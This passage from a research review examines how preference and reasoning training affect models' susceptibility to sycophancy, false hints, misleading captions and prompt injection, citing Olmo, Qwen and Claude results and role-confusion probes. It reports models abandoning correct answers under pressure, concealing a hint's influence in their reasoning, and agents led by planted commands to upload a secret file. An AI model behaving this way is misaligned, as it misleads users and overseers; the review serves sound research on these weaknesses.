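Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in Olmo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer once, with a reply such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Across 11 versions of the challenge, the model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals include arguments and citations, and the model already yielded to them 60.5% of the time after SFT, which may have left less room for an increase.

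Olmo 3's preference data did not reward agreement with the user, so that was not the cause. In about half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Across the full dataset, preferred answers endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken challenge.

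But Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO makes a model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, apparently even in habits that no single example shows. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained 15 models with different pairs of sources. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

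Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help. Blank and colleagues suggest that choosing sources with similar rates of sycophancy might help, but they did not test this at full scale. Human raters did not choose between the Qwen answers, so Olmo 3's increase is a side effect of how developers built the data, not of human approval.

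The training recipe seems to matter more than the method. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced how often the model gave in, which matches Yang and colleagues' rebuttal results. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with new answers from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate. Yao and colleagues also found that DPO made Tülu 3 give in less, but it made Olmo 2 give in more.

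### Accepting a claim and giving in to pressure

Yao and colleagues think researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they are measuring two behaviours: accepting a claim that appears alongside a question, and giving up an answer when the user objects.

All the base models that Yao and colleagues tested already accepted claims to some degree, and gave a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers compared how ten pairs of suggestions ranked in base and released models across four datasets, and found the same order in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without claiming it was right had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, and approval from the user can't explain that part of the effect.

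Giving in to an objection looked more like a product of later training. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models gave in more than half the time on questions where their original preference was weak. When the user's second message suggested a specific wrong answer, the trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions they had answered correctly. They adopted the same suggestion only 12% to 52% of the time when it came before the question. This behaviour was already present in the SFT models, so preference training did not introduce it.

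*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* complicates this division. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had a user state an opposing opinion. In most of the 30 lineages, models both followed the user's view and abandoned the supplied verdict before post-training began. In Olmo 3 7B, the tendency to abandon the verdict rose sharply when instruction data was added late in pretraining. Models may abandon a verdict more easily when someone else wrote it than when they reached it themselves, which could explain some of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results.

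In these lineages, the amount of yielding rose or fell by a median of only 11 percentage points between the base model and the release, but post-training largely determined which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting this pattern from the model's behaviour without pressure left some error. Adding data from its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of that error, while adding data from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Preference training can therefore leave the average almost unchanged while changing which questions the model yields on.

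The prompt format can also reverse the result when trained models are compared with their base models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that the trained version followed misleading cues significantly less than its base model in four of six cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 81% to 58%. But three of the comparisons changed direction in chat format, where four of the base models rarely answered ordinary questions correctly. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases in LLMs?*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base models the same prompts as their instruction-tuned versions. Most of the base models barely followed the cues, though Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. Some of this apparent resistance may be because the base models had not learned to use the format.

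### False hints in Olmo 3

Arav Dhoot (2026) tested Olmo 3 at four checkpoints with a hint that came from metadata rather than from the user. The metadata appeared above each question and listed a wrong letter in an answer field. Dhoot selected 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the model answered correctly in at least two of four tries without a hint. Each checkpoint then attempted each question 20 times. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

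| Checkpoint | How often it followed the false hint | Concealment when it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 run in 10 | Highest of the four |
| After SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 43%, the lowest |
| After DPO | Slightly less than after SFT | Above 50% |
| After RLVR | Lowest of the four | About the same as after DPO |

In this test, preference training made the model less likely to disclose that it was following the hint, but no more likely to follow it. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After DPO, it more often altered a number or reinterpreted the question so that the hinted answer appeared to follow. This fits evidence from finished models that preference training may make them less likely to mention cues.

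The base model's high rate of concealment means little, because most of those runs were long, repetitive texts that never mentioned the metadata. The base model also received a different prompt, with three worked examples, so the jump between the base and SFT models may partly be due to the prompt format. Some of the base model's apparent hint-following could also be chance. If it got half the questions wrong and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong options, it would choose the hinted letter in nearly 6% of runs without any hint.

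Dhoot also compared answers written with and without a chain of thought:

| Checkpoint | Difference (with reasoning minus without) |
|---|---|
| Base | −0.08 |
| After SFT | −0.11 |
| After DPO | +0.02 |
| After RLVR | −0.13 |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. Dhoot labels them differences in unfaithfulness, which the study defines as following the hint and then concealing it. But a model that answers without reasoning has no chain of thought in which to conceal anything, and Dhoot discusses the results in terms of whether the model follows the hint. If the numbers are differences in hint-following, reasoning made the model follow the hint less often at every checkpoint except the one after DPO, where the small increase was not statistically significant. Dhoot's explanation that the DPO model used its reasoning to justify the hint comes from reading transcripts, not from this comparison.

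A smaller run on 60 GPQA questions showed a similar pattern across the stages, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of questions. But the study still covers only one model family and one kind of hint. It can show that a training stage may affect how often a model follows a hint differently from how openly it admits doing so, but not what preference training usually does. An answer field in metadata also resembles a leaked answer key more than an opinion, so following it may have nothing to do with pleasing anyone. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to give in to a user's objection, while Dhoot found slightly less hint-following after DPO, so the two behaviours need not change together.

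### False premises in medical requests

*When helpfulness backfires* (Shan Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested requests whose premise contradicts something the model has learned. The researchers asked five leading models to write text that misrepresented the relationship between equivalent drugs, for instance by presenting one name for a drug as a safer alternative to another name for the same drug. A model that has learned that the names are equivalent has the information it needs to reject the request.

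Compliance was high in all five models and reached 100% in some cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training for helpfulness, but they tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of that training from other causes. They then tried prompts that explicitly allowed the model to reject a request and told it to recall the relevant facts first. They also fine-tuned models on examples of illogical requests. These measures brought rejection close to 100%, and the models kept their performance on general benchmarks. The fine-tuning tests also included requests unlike those in the training data. The models lost most of their compliance without losing general ability, which is evidence against a strict trade-off for this kind of false premise.

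### Does deference to users predict deference to documents?

In most of these experiments, the user states the false claim, but attackers often place it in a web page or a tool's output. Sycophancy may be a poor predictor of how a model treats a forged document if it is a tendency to please the user, but if it is part of a general tendency to accept claims in the context, a sycophantic model should be easy to fool with documents too.

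In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions the models could answer correctly, but added a wrong answer to the prompt. For each question, they kept the wrong answer the same and changed only who endorsed it. Experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed the models far more often than the user did. An unsupported claim from a neutral third party, however, was less persuasive than one from the user. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source.

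The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models weren't just being polite. The effect could still come from preference training, because a habit that training rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Models that deferred more to users also deferred more to other sources. On a mix of questions with right and wrong suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. Prompts that warned against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources, including correct ones. Across these interventions, the drop in deference to users and the drop in deference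 to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad see a possible trade-off between reducing sycophancy and keeping models responsive to useful information, but this comparison did not include any method that trains a model to tell good evidence from bad.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, reach a different conclusion from experiments inside the models. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models they tested. They then identified one internal direction associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user who claims expertise, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effects on how often the model accepted the wrong answer were:

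| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

Two other open models showed a similar separation, but Olmo 2 showed no clear one. These results are compatible with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's because two tendencies can rise and fall together across models while depending on partly different mechanisms. A model's sycophancy score is therefore a useful warning about how it treats documents, but a low score is not enough to show that it is safe. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this caution, since all nine models in its arithmetic tests accepted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user.

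There is less evidence on whether preference training changes how models treat sources other than the user. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a professor's endorsement moved the base models' log-odds by about 1 more than a bare mention did. Post-training raised this difference to between 2 and 4 in the Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, but left it roughly unchanged in models built on Llama 3.1, including Tülu 3. Post-training can therefore increase the weight a model gives to an apparent authority, though some recipes avoid this. However, the professor's opinion appeared in the user's own message, and all of these tests concern claims about an answer, not planted instructions.

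## Does learning to reason, or reasoning for longer, make models easier to mislead?

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, while a longer chain of thought changes only how much the model writes before it answers. The two may affect robustness differently. Training might teach a model to check its context while longer reasoning gives an attacker more chances to mislead it, or training might make the model more trusting while longer reasoning helps it. There is less evidence on training because studying it requires comparing checkpoints from different stages, whereas researchers can vary reasoning length with a setting. In one such checkpoint comparison, Olmo 3 followed a false hint in metadata least often after RLVR.

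### Training models to reason about images

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), on questions about counting objects and judging their positions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format. They tested the model repeatedly during training.

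They tested each checkpoint on ordinary questions and on two manipulated versions. In one, a caption before the question described the picture wrongly. In the other, they wrote a misleading opening for the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. The picture was unchanged, so a model that relied on it could detect the falsehood.

Accuracy rose during training on all three versions, so the trained model answered more manipulated questions correctly than it had before. But models trained only on ordinary questions still did much worse with a misleading caption than without one, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training can erode robustness. The improvement and the erosion could both be true if accuracy rises faster on clean questions than on manipulated ones. The accuracy curves combine questions the model could already answer with those it learned to answer during training,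 so they can't show whether its earlier knowledge became easier to overturn.

Consistency, meaning whether the conclusion of the chain of thought matches the final answer, showed a clearer loss. It tended to fall during training, even on ordinary questions. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged consistency, and two other judges usually agreed with it. Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness, but they use the word in a narrower sense than most research on hints. A chain of thought can match the answer and still leave out the hint that determined it.

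This drift is possible because the reward depends on the final answer. A model that argues for A and then answers B loses nothing if B is correct. Anthropic describes something similar in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model sometimes worked out that one answer to a science or mathematics question was right and then gave another. However, in the card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes that model's reasoning as a very accurate guide to its behaviour, so reasoning training need not lead to severe inconsistency.

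### When inconsistency protects a model

Zhao and colleagues also tested five public reasoning models that other groups had built from the same Qwen model. The models that best withstood a misleading opening were also the most inconsistent. A model that starts from a false argument can correct it in writing, follow it to the wrong answer, or keep arguing for the wrong answer and then give the right one. The third response resists the manipulation because its final answer is right, but it counts as inconsistent because that answer contradicts the reasoning.

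The model SpaceR tended to keep its correct answers in this way when it was confident in them without the manipulation. Two other models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, followed the false argument more often, and the probability they gave to the correct option fell close to zero. Adding a few words such as "but I think" after the false opening restored much of that probability, so the models had not lost the knowledge they needed.

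These results suggest a conflict between making a model's reasoning informative and making the model robust. If a model's answer depends heavily on its written reasoning, people can learn more by reading that reasoning, but an attacker can also do more by tampering with it. The trade-off need not be strict, because a model that corrected the false argument in writing would be robust and its answer would still match its reasoning.

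### Two remedies that failed together

The researchers tried two changes to the training. The first added captions and reasoning openings to some of the questions. Each question had a 60% chance of appearing unchanged and a 10% chance each of coming with a false caption, a true caption, a false opening or a true opening. They included true ones so that the model could not succeed by distrusting all added text.

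With this training, accuracy under misleading captions came close to accuracy on ordinary questions, but the gain against false openings was smaller. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models tend strongly to continue reasoning they have already begun, whereas they can treat a caption as outside information. The amount of practice may also matter, since Peng and colleagues put flawed openings on half of their safety prompts and got much better recovery from flawed reasoning in text models. Consistency still drifted downwards despite the added captions and openings.

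The second change was to reward an answer only if it was correct and the chain of thought supported it. This helped keep reasoning and answers consistent. But when the researchers combined it with the added captions and openings, the model learned to follow whatever text it was given.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of the added captions are true, and one model always copies the caption while a second checks the picture. The second model gets 55% of answers right, and its reasoning supports 80% of those correct answers.

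| Strategy | Average reward for correct answers | Average reward for correct answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the caption | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Check the picture | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Copying is always consistent, so the stricter reward doesn't reduce what the copier earns. It reduces what the checker earns by enough to make copying the better strategy. If the checker were right 80% of the time, it would earn 0.64 even under the stricter reward, and checking would be the better strategy. This fits the researchers' view that a model needs some ability to tell true text from false before such training can strengthen that ability.

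Zhao and colleagues conclude that standard verifiable rewards cannot produce both robustness and consistency unless the starting model already has this ability. This comes close to claiming a strict trade-off for weaker models, but it rests on a few training recipes tried mainly on one model. They also found that changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing the training data did, so small differences between recipes may mean little.

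### Why closed models did better

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models, lost less accuracy under the same manipulations. Their reasoning also matched their answers more often. They often detected conflicts between a caption and its picture but didn't always resolve them well. For example, one model called a cooler a "bucket" to make the picture agree with the caption.

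Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from how developers currently train open models, and that the task doesn't make it inevitable. The closed models show that a model trained to reason can be both more robust and more consistent than these open ones. But the closed and open models probably also differ in size and data, so the comparison doesn't show that the fine-tuning makes the difference.

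The closed models were also tested somewhat differently. The researchers could not write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, so they told it in the prompt to start from the false text, and such an instruction may be easier to disregard. They also left out responses that contained no answer. Because OpenAI and Google usually hide the full chain of thought, the judge may have compared the answer with only part of the model's reasoning.

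### Recovering from damaged reasoning

On text-only problems, reasoning models often recover from changes to their own reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They took a chain of thought that had led a model to the right answer, cut it at one of five points and changed it in one of seven ways. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic. The model continued the altered reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five answers were right.

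Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. Early changes did more harm than late ones. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps in one chain of thought, the two strongest models still got over 99% of answers right.

This seems to contradict Shuozhe Li and colleagues, who found that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered from corrupted solutions only 12% of the time before they trained it. In one of von Recum's tests, it recovered on 65% of problems. Li's team used GPT-5 to write the errors, while von Recum's team mostly changed one step and used a weaker model.

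Some of von Recum's inserted errors may not be errors. In one problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" step that the paper prints as an example correctly restates this condition. If many of the other inserted steps were also harmless, the recovery rates overstate how well models recover from errors.

### What doubt contributes

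Models that recovered often began with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not quite right". A classifier marked 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning as expressing doubt. This share rose sharply just after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

By contrast, when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing was meant to preserve the content, but it lowered accuracy the most consistently of the seven changes. Von Recum and colleagues infer that doubt helps models recover.

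Their follow-up test supports this better for irrelevant text than for falsehoods. They added "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain of thought raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the change came. Adding it after a wrong step or an invented fact raised the rate by at most about 1 point. The models already recovered from most of those changes, so there was little room to improve. Still, the test gives little reason to think that prompting a model to doubt will protect it from a plausible falsehood.

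A right answer also doesn't prove that a model noticed the change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of someone who has five apples and buys three more, where an altered step says they bought seven. A model may point out the mistake and answer eight, ignore the altered step and still answer eight, or carry the error forward and answer twelve. Only the first response shows that the model checked the step.

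### Reasoning training or size?

Von Recum and colleagues compared only reasoning models in their main tests, so those results don't show what reasoning training contributed. They also ran a smaller, more relevant test in which models had to find the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. The models included two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to think before answering and one to answer directly.

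| Task | Thinking version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 38.1% | 15.2% |
| Logical deduction | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Sorting words | 50.8% | 2.8% |

The thinking version was better on all five tasks, but on two by less than a point. The 2.8% for sorting words is so low that it may reflect a problem with the task or its format, and the two versions may differ in more than reasoning training. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the idea that learning to reason makes a model worse at spotting faulty reasoning.

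Model size also matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly completed solutions to school mathematics problems. An arithmetic error in the solution reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and large models' accuracy by far less. A false claim about what the problem's author thinks reduced small models' accuracy by only about 10%, but some of these claims were absurd, such as that the author thinks three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528.

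Von Recum's team had models continue each other's damaged reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when continuing reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered 67% of the time when continuing QwQ-32B's reasoning, hardly better than with its own. Recovery therefore depends mostly on the ability of the model that continues the reasoning.

### What happens when a model reasons for longer

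In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by setting limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, they inserted a marker that ends the reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped reasoning early, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

In their prompt-injection test, the data contained an instruction unrelated to the user's task, and the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret key that users tried to extract also rose, from about 60% to 80%. These results extend Zaremba and colleagues' findings on o1 to open models. However, a limit of 100 tokens probably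 cuts many chains of thought short, so part of the gain may come from letting the model finish its reasoning.

The researchers then scored the reasoning instead of the answer, counting a response as a failure if its chain of thought contained the unwanted text. On this measure, models scored much worse when they reasoned for longer. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000.

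Tong Wu and colleagues explain the drop with a simple bound. Suppose that every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens, 18% for 2,000 and 80% for 16,000.

Part of this is true by definition, because extending a text can't make it less likely to contain a harmful string. A model that writes such a string fails on this measure even if it later rejects the planted instruction. The formula also assumes that the risk never disappears, but a model that has recognised and dismissed an instruction may have no reason to repeat it.

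### Why a bad string is not a manipulated answer

Suppose a web page tells a model to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The model could start writing a recipe in its reasoning, then note that the user asked only for a summary and leave the recipe out. The user would get the right summary even though the reasoning contained the unwanted text. Tong Wu and colleagues make this point, noting that someone who plants an instruction usually cares about the final output. The fall in R1-Qwen-14B's score is therefore not evidence that longer reasoning made its answers easier to manipulate.

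Unwanted text in the reasoning matters if the reasoning can do harm. For example, a secret key has leaked as soon as an attacker can read it there. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In one public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tool use is the more important exception for prompt injection. If a model can send an email or call another program while it reasons, a bad step in the reasoning may have consequences before the model can correct it. Tong Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models that they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% with 8,000.

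This is a real concern for agents, but the experiment is only preliminary evidence. The models had no built-in ability to use tools in this way, so the calls were simulated. A model limited to 100 tokens may also have had little opportunity to call any tools, in which case its perfect score would be weak evidence of caution. A better test would also count how many of the useful calls each model made.

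### Longer reasoning and distraction

Yu-Hang Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, argue that longer reasoning makes final answers more fragile too. They measure this with an alignment loss rate:

alignment loss rate = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

They altered problems from AIME 2024 in two ways, either by adding an irrelevant sentence or by wrapping the problem in a story about a child who asks a grandparent for help with homework. The results for Qwen3-14B with the story were:

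| Reasoning limit | Clean problems | Problems in a story | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 31.66% | 28.75% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.00% | 31.66% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.16% | 32.91% | 33.1% |

The loss rate more than tripled, but the model still solved slightly more of the altered problems with reasoning than without it. Reasoning lost most of its benefit, adding 17.5 points on clean problems but only about 4 on problems in a story. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4 points is roughly one problem.

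Longer reasoning did reduce accuracy outright in one of their other tests. On logic questions with an irrelevant sentence, Qwen3-14B scored 55.2% without reasoning, 79.6% with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and 73.3% with up to 4,096. Too much reasoning can therefore reduce accuracy, although even the longest setting was far better than none. The irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of GLM-4.6, the most accurate model they tested, by at most 0.3 points.

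The term "alignment" overstates what this rate measures. The results show that irrelevant material can distract a model. This may be related to being misled but isn't the same, because neither alteration suggests a wrong answer, gives a false premise or plants an instruction.

Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each earlier token i gets a score sᵢ, and its share of attention is

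e^(sᵢ) / sum of e^(s) over all earlier tokens

The attention shares add up to 1, so every token of reasoning takes some attention away from the original question. If all scores are equal, a 500-token question gets 20% of the attention after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 11% after 4,000. Real scores are far from equal, but Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues found that attention to the input fell as the reasoning grew.

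Falling attention to the input could explain why a model stops following its instructions, but the irrelevant sentence is also part of the input, so its share of attention shrinks too. The model may also have copied the important parts of the question into its reasoning, where it can still attend to them. Falling attention is therefore a plausible contributor, but the measurements don't establish it as the cause.

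The proposed remedy, which requires no training, is to repeat the whole input after the reasoning, just before the model answers. In the paper's main test, on disguised harmful requests, this raised the refusal rates of two Qwen models by 0.4 to 7.6 points. It could have a drawback when the context has been manipulated, because any false rule or planted instruction in the input would be repeated too.

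### Refusals that reasoning rarely changes

Longer reasoning made little difference to refusals in Tong Wu's tests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning length. This may be because whether a model refuses is largely settled before it starts to write. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning to predict whether each model would eventually refuse.

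The classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen case of compliance. The model's first word predicted very little, so the information was in the model's internal state.

Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought at several points and had the model answer repeatedly from each point. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the decision rarely changed. Models wrote passages in which they seemed to change their minds, but about 74% of these came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

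They then compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply more when they reasoned, including with harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, including harmless requests. Reasoning shifted each model's balance between unsafe compliance and over-refusal but did not reduce both.

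This evidence is about refusal, not misleading context. A model may recognise a dangerous request almost at once, but it usually has to do some checking to find out that a comment gives the wrong result for a calculation. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, even a short chain of thought helped a model with that kind of checking. The refusal findings still weaken any general claim that models use their reasoning to deliberate about whatever matters in a request.

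### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic's system cards report a more direct test of robustness to manipulated context, comparing the same Claude models with and without extended thinking under prompt-injection attacks.

In coding tasks, thinking made three Claude models more resistant to an automated attacker. Single attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 18.3% of the time with thinking and 31.6% without it. The rates were 0.3% and 0.7% for Opus 4.5, and 7.03% and 17.44% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack with or without thinking.

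The results were less favourable when models operated a computer through its screen or browsed the web. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, with thinking on and then off:

| Model | Computer use: on / off | Browser: on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.45% / 16.23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.40% / 5.06% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
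| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% / 14.4% | 50.7% / 47.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.46% / 0.39% | 40.0% / 41.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% / 0.39% | 5.9% / 3.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |

The first three rows come from the Opus 4.6 card and the last four from the Opus 4.8 card. The two cards used different attacks, so their results aren't comparable. Attacks on the same model succeeded more often with thinking than without it in nine of the 14 comparisons, and less often in five. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The two largest are Sonnet 4.5's in computer use and Opus 4.8's in the browser, and in both, thinking made the model easier to attack.

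Thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half, but raised the success rate of browser attacks by about three quarters. The browser test covered 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 environments with thinking on and 60 with it off. Anthropic counted only the planted instructions that the model saw, so a tendency to visit more pages when thinking can't by itself explain the gap.

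The Opus 4.8 card doesn't explain why thinking helped in one setting and hurt in the other. A model may find it easier to tell a planted instruction from its task in a code repository than on a web page, where it often has to do what the page says in order to finish, but this explanation is untested. The attacks may also have contributed, because professional testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic reused them on the other models. The results therefore don't necessarily show how either mode of Opus 4.8 would fare against attacks designed for it.

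The number of attempts an attacker gets can reverse a result. In computer use, single attempts succeeded slightly more often against Opus 4.8 with thinking on than with it off. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases, it succeeded at least once in seven cases with thinking on and nine with thinking off, so the successes with thinking on must have been concentrated in fewer cases. A difference of two cases out of 14 is weak evidence either way.

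Attacks on Opus 4.6 also succeeded more often with thinking in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. With 100 attempts in each of 19 scenarios, the success rate was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic says that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and correctly notes that this reversal did not appear in its other tests of Opus 4.6. The claim about earlier models needs qualifying, because the same system card reports that browser attacks succeeded more often with thinking against both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could not examine the Gray Swan scenarios or the model's responses, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

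Additional safeguards, such as classifiers that detect planted instructions and alert the model, reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 to 0.5% of attempts with thinking and none without it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

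Which model was used usually mattered much more than whether it was thinking. In the same browser environments, about half of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 with or without thinking, compared with about one in twenty against Mythos Preview. Both models can think before they act, so the ability to reason cannot explain that gap.

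## Does the weakness come from this training or from language models in general?

Preference training and reasoning training both start from a base model that may already be easy to mislead. Pretraining teaches a model to use anything in the preceding text that helps to predict the next token, regardless of who wrote it or what authority they had. The model would therefore use a false rule about spam as it would any other relevant text. If the weakness comes from pretraining, RLHF and reasoning training do not cause it, but at most fail to remove it.

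If the weakness instead comes from language models in general, base models should be misled at least as often as models given this training. The failures should also stem from how language models read text.

### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose a cause for this weakness. They argue that a model judges who wrote a passage mainly by its style and gives much less weight to role tags, the special tokens that mark each source. They call the resulting errors role confusion.

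Ye and colleagues measured this by training role probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's role from the model's internal state at that token. They put each passage of web text inside the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. The words were the same each time, so the probe could learn only how the tags change the model's internal state. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data because their tags and style always agree, so the probe could have learned to rely on style.

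They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, held with OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to the chain-of-thought role for passages that were actually chain of thought.

| Tags in the conversation | Probability of the chain-of-thought role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

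The probe had learned only to detect tags, but removing or falsifying them made almost no difference. The model evidently represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open models, Ye and colleagues put users' messages inside tool tags, which resembles hiding a command in a web page. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, compared with 84% to nearly 100% under the correct tags. For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, almost any text at the start registered as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5% as system text.

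### Whether confusion predicts successful attacks

Ye and colleagues next ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent based on gpt-oss-20b upload a secret file. The planted command was always the same, but the text around it varied and sometimes included a claim about its source. They measured how strongly the model registered the command as user text before it generated anything. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

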